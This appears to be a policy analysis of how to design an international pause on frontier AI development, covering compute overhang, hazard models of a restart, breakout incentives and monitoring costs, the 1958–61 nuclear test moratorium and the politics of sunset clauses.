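Training data can also accumulate. Developers increasingly train models on other models' output, including records of attempts at difficult tasks. A company could generate a large supply of this data before a pause and use it afterward. During the pause, it could also pay an outside firm to generate data with the company's models and send back the best results, while counting the work as ordinary customer service. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data. It suggests that auditors with the access of a privileged employee check compliance.

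Publication affects how many developers benefit from methods discovered during a pause. Under Plan A, companies publish their research, and a consortium of governments decides which methods are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that anyone who broke the deal could apply all the forbidden methods almost at once. As more countries and companies acquired enough chips, more of them could carry out a dangerously fast intelligence explosion. An estimate that covered only the leading company would miss this growth in the number of capable developers.

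### How a faster restart changes the risk

Gan's calculations suggest that the source of the danger determines whether a faster restart would be more dangerous, which is the usual worry about an overhang. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard accrues with each month that a model is in use, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard accrues with each advance in capability, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. If a laboratory spreads the same advance over two years instead of one, its step hazard stays the same, but it is exposed to state hazard for twice as long.

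Gan's scenario begins when AI can do all the work of software engineers and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project. He splits the danger equally between state and step hazard, and assumes it rises so steeply with capability that three-quarters of it falls in the last three months.

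Gan combines risks over time by adding up the hazard at each moment. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.386.

In section 8.2 of the paper, he asks what a pause would do if safety researchers learned nothing from it. The pause lasts 12 months and begins at the start of the scenario, when the model in use is relatively safe and its state hazard is 0.00235 a month. Waiting therefore adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard. Compute quadruples in the meantime, so the laboratory later moves through the more dangerous levels faster than it would without the pause, which avoids 0.201 of state hazard. Step hazard stays the same because the laboratory makes the same advances.

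| Cumulative hazard | Full speed | After a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| State hazard while waiting | 0 | 0.028 |
| State hazard during development | 0.693 | 0.492 |
| Step hazard | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Total | 1.386 | 1.213 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 70.3% |

The pause lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, entirely because of the compute overhang. If compute had not grown, the pause would only have added the hazard of waiting.

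A pause that begins at month 12.8 leaves the risk unchanged, and one that begins later raises it. During a later pause, people would spend the 12 months living with a more dangerous model, while the time saved afterwards would be worth about as much as before. If every model carried the same state hazard, a pause would raise the risk whenever it began, because the whole process would take longer.

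A slowdown can also do worse than an early pause. When Gan caps capability research at 7.7% of compute, again with no safety learning, the risk rises by 5.4 points because the laboratory spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones.

The size of the benefit depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grew 2.5 times a year instead of four, with the same 18-month timetable and 75% starting risk, risk would fall by about 3.6 points under Gan's equations.

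All these results assume that step hazard is proportional to speed. Under that assumption, a laboratory that moves twice as fast runs twice the step hazard each month for half as many months, so the total doesn't change. But speed might itself cause mistakes, since a team with one month to test a model may miss a fault that it would have found in two. Gan acknowledges this problem and cites a 2026 paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. He follows their method of separating risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. If hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, a laboratory that catches up quickly after a pause could face more risk than if it had never stopped.

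If monthly step hazard in the example instead rises with the square of speed, and the full-speed risk is still 75%, the pause would raise the risk to about 78%. The faster restart would add about 0.29 to cumulative step hazard, which is more than the pause would take off state hazard. Gan doesn't report this case, but it follows from his equations. With no safety learning, the early pause stops being helpful once step hazard rises faster than speed to the power of about 1.65, and nobody has measured the actual exponent.

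Gan's working paper illustrates how the risks interact, and he says its numbers are not estimates. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked the output himself. The 75% starting risk is higher than many experts would accept. If it were 10%, the top of the range of medians that Gan quotes from surveys of AI researchers, the same pause would lower the risk by about 1.2 percentage points. The scenario also leaves out rivals, which could take the lead because the first new model after the pause would arrive a year late.

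A drafter who thinks the main danger comes from running powerful models should worry less about a fast restart than about pausing too late. If rushed advances are the main danger, limiting the overhang or the speed of the restart matters much more. Safety learning could outweigh both considerations, since a strict safety regime cuts the risk from 75% to about 40% in the AI Futures Project's example.

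### What happened to other technologies

In 2023, some critics argued that an overhang could make a pause worse than no pause at all. Heninger set out their reasoning with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips would continue to improve, so developers could train much larger models as soon as the ban ended, and capabilities might quickly return to their old trend. Safety researchers would have less time to study each new generation of models, and the public less time to get used to it.

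People often combine that argument with a weaker one. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that an overhang would make a pause harmful overall from the claim that it would make a pause less helpful than a naive estimate suggests. In the earlier example, a 12-month delay loses seven months, which supports the weaker claim. The stronger claim needs a further reason to think the fast restart does more harm than the remaining delay and the safety research do good.

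Heninger looked for precedents in two collections of data on technological progress, which held 135 entries and 21 case studies. He wanted cases in which an outside event had stopped a technology while its main input kept improving, and a burst of progress had followed. After examining several hundred graphs, he found one case that came close.

That case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, and apart from a new record in 1947, little changed until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly over the next two years, though they did not quite return to the earlier trend. Few people had spent much money on the record, and Heninger thought somebody might have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more.

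Other apparent examples were weaker. Progress in optical cables stalled and then caught up, but technical difficulties caused the delay, not an outside ban. American Prohibition was a ban that was later lifted, but Heninger could not find comparable data on the cost of producing alcohol, and people drank less after Prohibition than before it. A reply in the discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* described the US navy between the world wars as a possible partial case. But other great powers' navies did not follow this pattern, and international tension probably explained fleet sizes better than technology did.

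Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one. He considered an overhang plausible and bad, but not the default outcome. Part of his reasoning was that governments rarely lift a ban completely, but that is a reason to doubt that the restart will happen at all rather than to expect a slow one.

A commenter on the AI Impacts post raised a stronger objection. Many technologies advance mainly through research on the technology itself, so a ban stops the work that would let them catch up. AI may depend more on compute, which would continue to get cheaper. The land speed record fits this objection, because other buyers paid for better engines while the record went unbroken. Companies that serve AI customers could do the same for chips. Heninger found that catch-up growth is uncommon, but his search turned up very few bans or outside interruptions that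 resembled an AI pause.

### Limiting the supply of new chips

Governments could keep the overhang small by restricting the stock of chips. Senator Sanders's bill to halt new data centres would have part of this effect, though he did not design it for that purpose. Forethought recommends that a US–China deal begin with a ban on building new chip factories and adding compute, while letting developers make slow progress through better methods. If the deal collapsed, developers would need time to build more data centres before they could speed up much.

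A ban that covers only new factories would leave existing ones running. If the stock is growing 2.5-fold a year when the ban begins, the factories are adding chips at an annual rate equal to about 92% of the existing stock. If they continue at that rate and no chips wear out, the stock reaches 2.8 times its starting level after 24 months and 5.6 times after 60 months. Without the ban, it would have reached 6.3 times after 24 months and 98 times after 60. The ban would therefore greatly reduce growth in the stock over a five-year pause, but governments would also have to limit production or sales to prevent an overhang altogether.

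A limit on AI chip production might be easier to enforce than limits on many other goods. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, only a few companies can design AI chips, among them Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. The post makes this point about Plan A's joint US–Chinese control over new chips, but such joint control could also support a production limit.

Kokotajlo said in an interview that he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres, but he had reasons to prefer more chips. Extra compute could help the economy and make it practical to use safer but less efficient AI, such as models that reason in readable text, which developers might want even if it took ten times as much compute as reasoning in numbers people cannot interpret. He also suspected that new methods carried more risk than larger versions of familiar models, and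 nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm the way governments can destroy a data centre.

Forethought agrees that progress through compute is probably easier to make safe, but is unsure which approach is better overall. It leans towards limiting chips first because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments that change their minds can permit new data centres, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing ones. That argument seems persuasive for a pause with an uncertain end, provided that the pause also limits research on dangerous methods, since the algorithmic overhang would otherwise keep growing.

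### Mutually assured compute destruction

AI 2040 proposes letting countries build large numbers of chips on the condition that their rivals can destroy those chips. It calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy the other's new data centres, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

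Both countries would first declare their AI chips and let each other inspect them. Kokotajlo thinks this is feasible because about 99% of the compute that matters for AI progress is in large data centres. The equipment for checking compliance would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

Kokotajlo describes two ways to carry out the destruction and would use both. The United States and China could each make new chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the other country. They could also build their new data centres within each other's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If troops came to seize a data centre, its staff would presumably wreck the chips first. He hopes this would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on sites near Washington or other cities.

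The economic cost would be huge, as Kokotajlo accepts. He wants it to be high enough that no government would destroy data centres over a tariff dispute, but low enough that one would do so to stop an intelligence explosion it feared. The cost would rise over time as more of the economy came to depend on AI. Forethought argues that governments would have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry too, because otherwise the country that broke the deal could quickly rebuild. By then, these could make up most of the physical economy.

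The plan also depends on a fast response. If an intelligence explosion takes only a day, inspectors who need several days to confirm a violation will be too late. The country responsible could copy its models and methods elsewhere before anyone destroyed its data centres, and could use troops to delay an attack. With three or more AI powers, each would have to rely on others to act. Forethought gives the example of Europe placing some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, so that the United States could not destroy all of Europe's compute without China's help.

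Forethought mainly questions whether a government would go through with destroying a violator's data centres. Fear of retaliation discourages a country from attacking under the nuclear doctrine, but under Plan A it could discourage a country from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the deal in 2040, China would have to accept the loss of its own data centres to destroy America's. China might also end up relatively weaker, because in the scenario each country keeps chips equal to its pre-deal stock in storage, safe from destruction. China would have about half as much compute as the United States before the destruction, but only a tenth as much afterwards.

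Kokotajlo concedes that governments might hold back if they thought a rival's project would probably be safe. He still considers that outcome better than an unrestricted race, because countries would have had several years to study the risks. As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the economy before anyone could intervene. A critic of the AI Futures Project plan complained that it goes into detail about destroying compute but has almost no procedures for making decisions.

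Compute destruction would apply only if the deal broke down. If governments ended the pause in 2040 as planned, developers would keep their whole stock of compute, which Forethought estimates would be roughly 10,000 times what they had in 2030. A limit on new chips would reduce the overhang both at a planned restart and after a collapse. If governments let the stock grow, they would need another way to keep the restart slow, such as releasing the compute for training in stages.

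## Checking whether parties will prepare for the restart or break out early

During a pause, parties can compete within the rules to be best placed when it ends, which is a preparation race, or they can restart early, secretly or openly, which is a breakout. Inspectors can report a breakout as a violation, but they have no grounds to object to preparation that the agreement permits. Drafters who want less preparation have to forbid it or make it less useful.

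### Lawful preparation and breakout

Lawful preparation can include building data centres, storing training data, hiring researchers and planning training runs. Suppose a company needs four months to plan a large run and assemble the data, then three months to train the model. If it finishes the planning and data work during the pause, it has a new model three months after the restart, while an unprepared rival needs seven. Each company has to prepare in case the other does, and if both prepare, neither gains an advantage but both have new models sooner.

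The wording of the pause determines where preparation ends and breakout begins. Using a small model to test the software for a large training run counts as preparation if the law bans only large runs, but as a violation if it also bans capability research. Hiring is harder to classify, because a company could recruit a hundred people for safety research and move them to capability research on the day of the restart, and an inspector could not tell from their contracts whether it planned to.

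Preparation also makes a breakout faster, because the data centres, data and staff that a company gathers for a lawful restart would be just as useful for a secret one.

### How a known last round can unravel cooperation

According to one argument from game theory, a fixed end date could make a pause collapse long before that date. Suppose two countries choose in each round whether to keep pausing or break out, and score points as follows. Each cell lists country A's score first and country B's second.

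| | B pauses | B breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 51, 51 | 22, 63 |
| A breaks out | 63, 22 | 39, 39 |

A single round is a prisoner's dilemma. A scores more by breaking out whether B pauses (63 instead of 51) or breaks out (39 instead of 22), and the same is true of B. Both therefore break out and score 39, although both would have scored 51 by pausing.

Repeated rounds let each country punish the other for breaking out. If B will never pause again after A breaks out, A gains 12 points in that round and loses 12 in every later one. As long as there is always at least an even chance of another round, A gains nothing on average by breaking out.

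Suppose both countries know that the eighth round is the last. Neither can punish a breakout in round 8, so both break out then. Each therefore expects the other to break out in round 8 whatever happens in round 7, so pausing in round 7 earns no reward and both break out then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both countries break out from round 1 onward. They score 312 points each over the eight rounds instead of 408. This reasoning from the last round back to the first is called backward induction.

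A sunset date resembles a known last round in a repeated game, while an end condition leaves the parties unsure how many rounds remain. The argument that a known last round leads to early breakout holds only if each country is certain that the other will reason backward from that round to the first. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and three colleagues showed that a little doubt about this can be enough to sustain cooperation. If one country thinks the other may keep pausing until someone breaks the pause, it can do better by pausing too until near the end.

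### What players did in the laboratory

The scores in the table come from an experiment at New York University. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play in pairs for either four or eight rounds. The students knew the number of rounds and saw their partner's choice after each one. They played 20 or 30 of these games for cash, changing partners after each game. Some students played with the scores above, and others played a harder version in which a player who defected (the equivalent of breaking out) against a cooperating partner scored 87 and the partner scored 5.

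The researchers summarised each version by how much trust it demands. They compared a player who always defects with one who cooperates until the partner defects. Cooperation is the better opening only if the chance that the partner is also a conditional cooperator exceeds

ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g),

where H is the number of rounds, g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from being the one who cooperates. Both g and ℓ are multiples of the 12 points that mutual cooperation adds. In the easier game g is 1 and ℓ is about 1.42, so the chance is 19% over eight rounds and 41% over four.

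| Version | Trust needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |
| Easier, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Harder, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Harder, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |

Cooperation almost vanished in the last round of every version, as backward induction predicts, but defection spread towards the first round very slowly. With experience, most students settled on cooperating until a chosen round and defecting from then on. The best reply to a partner who will defect in round 7 is to defect in round 6, so defection gradually began earlier. In the easier eight-round game, among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for cooperation to collapse moved one round earlier for every ten games. In simulations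 of up to 1,000 games, cooperation in that version kept declining, but first-round rates could stay above 80% even after long experience. In the other three versions, simulated cooperation soon fell below 10%.

The two versions that required 41% trust had statistically indistinguishable rates of first-round cooperation, though one lasted twice as long as the other. Embrey and colleagues concluded that longer games encourage cooperation by making it more valuable, not because people struggle to reason back through more rounds. This suggests that a pause's length matters less than what a party would gain by breaking out and lose if its rival broke out first.

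In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked student players what they expected their partners to do and found the answers generally accurate. The students also expected different behaviour in games with a known end than in games without one.

A government would probably go through one pause, not thirty, so it would have little chance to learn from experience, though its advisers might work out the logic in advance. A greater difference is that a student who defects gains points immediately and openly, whereas a country that restarts in secret may need many months to gain anything, and its rival may not find out until then.

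### How long a halted leader stays ahead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds these delays into a model of two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both have agreed to stop capability research. The follower's catch-up time is how long it would need to reach the leader's level if it secretly resumed research while the leader stayed halted.

At the start of the pause, the catch-up time is 12 months, twice the follower's lag. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning it picks up methods the leader has already developed. Diffusion supplies about 81% of the follower's progress at first, but it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6%, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks. The follower covers the last stretch mostly through its own slower research.

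If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

T = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start. Gan's figures make u about 4.4, which gives almost 16 months. The actual figure is 12 because the follower's research accelerates along the way, as its compute grows and its models become more useful to researchers.

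During a pause that both countries respect, neither side's models improve, but both keep adding chips. If compute grows as in Gan's earlier paper, a follower that breaks out in month 12 does its own research twice as fast as one that breaks out on the first day, though diffusion is no faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months for a breakout in month 12 and 5.7 months for one in month 24, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

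A rule that gives inspectors a fixed time to find a violation can therefore fail partway through the pause. If inspectors have one year to detect a breakout, and they find one ten months after it began in month 12, they will have met their target. But the follower would already have been ahead for more than a month.

### How the agreement clock reaches month 18.9

Gan then asks when both countries would still prefer to keep the agreement. He gives each of them the same four payoffs.

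| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other doesn't respond | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 20% | 0.6 |

These figures assume that surviving is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. When both pause, each has a 90% chance of keeping a total value of 3 (1 for surviving and 2 for its half of control), which gives 2.7, or 2.5 after subtracting 0.2 for pausing. Gan chose all of these numbers for illustration, and he notes that there is no evidence to guide the values for survival and control.

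If a country breaks out and its rival detects this within the catch-up time and restarts, both end up racing and the violator gets 1.0. Otherwise the violator gets 3.2. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, so a breakout stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%.

That chance depends on how intensively the countries monitor each other and for how long. If monitoring a violator produces m findings a month on average, the chance of at least one finding in w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, m times w must be at least 0.383. A 12-month catch-up time therefore requires 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. A shorter catch-up time requires more intensive monitoring to give the same chance.

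Pausing together instead of racing adds 1.5 to each country's payoff, and monitoring subtracts 27 times m, where m is the monitoring intensity in findings a month. Monitoring is therefore worthwhile only up to 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that intensity, the countries need 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months, to have a good enough chance of catching a violator. The catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the necessary monitoring subtracts more than pausing together adds.

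| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of sufficient monitoring | Gain from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford twice as much of it and need a catch-up time of only 3.4 months, so cooperation holds through month 31.8 instead of month 18.9. If it costs twice as much, they need 13.8 months, which they never have, so they cannot agree to pause. Cooperation holds only through month 10.9 if a country takes two months to restart after learning of a breakout, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If both sides commit to doing the same safety research and inspectors verify it, the pause becomes more valuable and cooperation holds through month 25.5.

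The date is much less certain than the direction of change. When Gan replaces the chosen catastrophe risks with those of his own scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even after it discovers a breakout. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where full-speed development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, the parties gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. A drafter could use the method, but would need values that the governments concerned recognise as their own.

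Monitoring can also meet the deterrence standard and still miss most violations. A 32% chance of detection removes the incentive to break out, but a country that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that wants to be confident of catching a violator, rather than relying on incentives to deter it, would need far cheaper monitoring than the example assumes.

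A further assumption is that a follower wins the contest by passing the leader's frozen level. In Gan's scenario, a follower could break out on the first day, overtake a leader that waited the full 36 months, and still lose the race to the final stage of development, because the leader does research much faster once it restarts. Breaking out would then help the follower only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for an attack or coercion.

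### Why closer rivals have less time

A follower with as much compute as the leader, still six months behind but doing all its own research, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Its research speeds up as chips accumulate and doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country in the example would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, but by Gan's formula it would hold for only about five months.

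If two countries have equally capable models, either one takes the lead as soon as it secretly improves a model. An agreement between them can work only if a small lead is worth little. The countries cooperate until month 12.4 if winning takes a lead equal to the first 12 months of full-speed progress, but they never start cooperating if six months' worth is enough.

The leading country therefore has to choose when to negotiate. It could wait until the follower has caught up and has more to offer, but by then a pause would be harder to sustain. If it negotiates early, it has more time to respond to a breakout, but the follower may object to a deal that keeps it in second place. Gan's figures reflect part of that objection. If the leader would keep 55% of control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement runs out at month 10.8.

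### How a restart date can protect the final months

Gan's model also gives a reason to favour a fixed date. In a 36-month pause, for example, a follower that breaks out at month 31.8 would need 4.2 months to catch up, which is exactly the time remaining. If it breaks out later, the leader will lawfully restart before the follower can overtake it, even if nobody detects the violation.

The leader stays ahead if a rival would need longer to catch up than the leader needs to detect and answer a breakout, or longer than the time left in the pause. Early in the pause, the leader relies on detection, and near the end, too little time remains for a rival to catch up, but the leader is vulnerable in between. In the 36-month example, at the original monitoring cost, cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9 and the protected final stretch begins at month 31.8, leaving a gap of almost 13 months.

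A shorter pause, such as one of 24 months, would have no such gap, because its final stretch would begin at about month 16.5, when monitoring would still be affordable. The longest pause without a gap would last about 25.8 months, which is 18.9 months plus the 6.9 months of catch-up time at that point. Gan doesn't work out these cases, but they follow from his figures. A five-year pause like Plan A's would have a gap of more than three years unless governments made monitoring much cheaper or slowed the growth of compute.

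This reverses part of the argument from backward induction. A player in a laboratory game who defects in the last round collects the full reward at once, but a country that breaks out a month before the restart gains only a month of extra work. It therefore has little reason to take the risk, and its rival has little reason to strike first. An end condition doesn't reduce the incentive to break out in this way, because a follower can always hope that the leader will stay halted long enough for a breakout to succeed.

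The protection stops the follower from overtaking, but not from starting a large training run six weeks early and narrowing the gap. If AI research is speeding up so much that six weeks matter, a last-minute breakout becomes tempting again, and fear of one could lead a rival to start seven weeks early. This pressure would be strongest between equal rivals, since neither has a lead to lose. An expiry date also doesn't discourage lawful preparation for the restart.

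### The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain once agreed to something close to a dated pause. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing nuclear weapons for one year if the other two did the same (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The halt was to begin on 31 October, when negotiators would meet in Geneva to discuss a permanent ban.

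All three countries used the ten weeks' notice to run last-minute tests. Time reported that Valerian Zorin, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, said his country meant to keep testing until it had roughly matched the American and British tests for that year. An AI pause with a start date some months away would give companies a similar reason to finish their largest training runs first, and the companies furthest behind might try hardest to do so.

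The one-year term ended without a restart. Talks were due to resume in Geneva on 12 October 1959, and the US government thought this left too little time before the deadline, so it extended its halt to 31 December. Britain did the same. The next day the Soviet Union promised not to test until another country did, according to Time. On 29 December the United States announced that its commitment was over but promised to give public notice before any test, according to the nuclear history site Sonicbomb. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless the Western powers did.

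| Period | End date in force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1958 to 31 October 1959 | One year | Washington and London extended the halt |
| November and December 1959 | 31 December 1959 | The American commitment lapsed, but nobody resumed testing |
| January 1960 to August 1961 | None | The Soviet Union resumed testing after 20 months |

The halt thus lasted past two expiry dates and broke down later, when no expiry date was in force. This is only weak evidence against a simple version of backward induction. The parties could extend either date and were still negotiating, so neither date was a known last round. The breakdown also came during a crisis over Berlin, which might have ended the moratorium even if it had had an expiry date. Still, the episode suggests that an expiry date need not trigger a restart if each side expects the other to hold back for a while longer.

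On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. American officials had learned of the announcement in advance through intelligence channels and were already drafting a reply, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. On 1 September the Soviet Union exploded a 16-kiloton bomb in the atmosphere, the first test in a series whose magnitude the Nuclear Weapon Archive calls unprecedented. A chronology published by the human rights organisation ICAAD lists two bombs in late October with estimated yields of 30 and 50 megatons.

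A country cannot organise such a series overnight. Realtime 1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* quotes President Kennedy's complaint that the Soviet Union had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". Yet the moratorium was a set of voluntary promises not to explode weapons, so designing bombs and readying test sites broke no promise. The Soviet Union breached its pledge not to resume first only when it openly began testing again.

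The United States had also considered resuming tests. Its military chiefs had pressed for them since early 1961, and Kennedy was studying the question when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. But on 9 October the Pentagon was still asking him to approve a comprehensive series and a schedule, as the U.S. State Department's *October 1961* shows, and American atmospheric tests did not resume until the following April. Kennedy chose part of that delay, so its length doesn't measure how unprepared the country was.

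In the 16 months from the collapse of the moratorium to the end of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons. Between 1953 and 1958, they and Britain had carried out 231 atmospheric tests, or about 39 a year. At that rate, the three countries would have carried out about 160 tests from November 1958 to the end of 1962 without a pause, fewer than the two countries carried out in those 16 months. The comparison is rough, because the later figure includes underground tests and testing might have accelerated anyway, but the two countries do seem to have been catching up on tests they had missed.

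Monitoring was a main obstacle to a permanent ban on nuclear tests. American officials at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Kennedy later considered accepting five or six, while Khrushchev offered two or three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The monitoring cost in Gan's model covers only resources. A government might refuse even inexpensive inspections of its data centres if they would reveal military secrets or show how far behind the country was.

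### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear explosion is much easier to detect than a training run. In 1958 an international group of experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The Soviet Union announced its restart and did not try to hide it. Inspectors looking for a secret training run would depend on records, chip counts and electricity use, and a violator might stay hidden for months. We can therefore learn little from the moratorium about the long, undetected breakout that determines Gan's clock.

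The United States could also respond slowly without much danger. Both countries already had large arsenals, and a bomb, unlike an AI model, does not help to design its successor. A head start of two weeks, or even seven months, therefore did not leave the other side defenceless. In an AI pause with a short catch-up time, a country that waited seven months to respond could lose its lead for good.

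In 1961 the governments that had made the promises also controlled the weapons programmes. A pause on AI would have to bind private companies, and one of them could break out against its own government's wishes. A rival state might not believe that the government was uninvolved, and could restart in response.

Preparation is also harder to interpret for AI. A government that readies a test site during a moratorium is probably planning to test, so satellite photographs of the work would be a useful warning. An AI company that builds a data centre during a pause may only be meeting customer demand. Inspectors could count every chip in the building and still not know whether the company intended to serve customers, wait for the restart or begin early.

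## Expecting pressure on lawmakers as an expiry date approaches

A sunset clause sets the date on which a pause lapses, but lawmakers can change that date, so everyone with a stake in it has reason to lobby them. AI companies could be expected to press for a lapse and safety campaigners for renewal. Research on temporary laws and the history of three American ones suggest that the outcome depends not only on which side is stronger but also on which rules would apply after a lapse, and sometimes on disputes unrelated to the law.

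### Who has to win the vote

Supporters of a temporary law have to pass it again to keep it, while supporters of a permanent law only have to block its repeal. Passing a law in the United States normally takes a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. Suppose that when a pause is about to expire, the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70% chance of supporting it, independently of one another. A pause with a sunset clause would have a 34% chance of renewal, because all three would have to support it (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A permanent pause would have only a 3% chance of repeal, because all three would have to oppose it. In practice, party loyalty makes the three lean the same way, which reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it.

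The legal scholar Jacob Gersen writes in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that when the First Congress debated import duties in 1789, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date, the president or a single house could block repeal.

An expiry date also concentrates lobbying as it approaches. Gersen distinguishes the effort of passing a law from the effort of defending it against repeal. Opponents of a three-year law have little reason to attack it in the second year, because they can block its renewal more easily in the third. Opponents of a ten-year law at first treat it as if it were permanent. Congress would therefore probably see fairly little lobbying over a two-year pause in the first year and much more in the second. But Congress does sometimes repeal a temporary law early, as it did with the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 three years into its five-year term.

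According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, whether a temporary law is renewed depends on the permanent policy that would apply without it, and on whether certain key legislators can accept that policy. A senator with the deciding vote might prefer a licensing system to a pause, and a pause to no regulation. If nothing else regulates frontier AI, she votes to renew the pause. If Congress has already passed a licensing law that takes effect when the pause expires, she lets the pause lapse, although her opinion of it is the same in both cases.

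### How repeated deadlines benefit legislators

A deadline lets legislators bargain over the same benefit more than once. If a tax break is worth $1 billion a year to a company that values each year's benefit at 90% of the previous year's, then by Gersen's formula a permanent break is worth $10 billion today (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9)) and a two-year break $1.9 billion (1 + 0.9). The company would spend less to win the two-year break, but it would have to return to Congress every two years. Gersen thinks legislators may gain more from a series of short deals than from one long one. A likely reason is that companies won't pay full price in advance for a permanent deal that a later Congress can undo.

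Economists call gains of this kind rents. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, argues that uncertainty about expiring tax provisions lets legislators extract rents from lobbyists, and that many of these provisions are permanent in practice despite their expiry dates. By 2014, more than fifty American tax provisions were neither permanent nor repealed, according to *Breaking the Spell of Tax Budget Magic* (2014).

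In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) recommends a general presumption against temporary laws. She argues that legislators avoid the limits a sunset is meant to impose when they gain politically from doing so, that repeated expiry disrupts planning, and that temporary laws don't usually give lawmakers better information. Part of her case is specific to budgets, because legislators use expiry dates to get around rules that limit spending and tax cuts. They would have little reason to do this with an AI pause. But they would still have an incentive to keep lobbyists anxious, since a legislator could seek donations both from companies that wanted the pause to lapse and from groups that wanted it renewed. A six-month extension would leave both still needing the legislator's help.

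### What an expiry date gains for a law's supporters

Supporters of a law accept these drawbacks mainly because a temporary version is easier to pass. A legislator who doubts that AI is dangerous may tolerate a two-year pause but not an open-ended one. Gersen considers it almost certain that temporary laws are easier to pass at first, though he relies on reasoning and anecdote. Underhill and Ayres (2022) report in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* that no earlier study had prospectively tested whether a sunset clause changes people's support for a law. Their experiment asked American adults about bills from the opposing party, so it bears more on public opinion than on votes in Congress.

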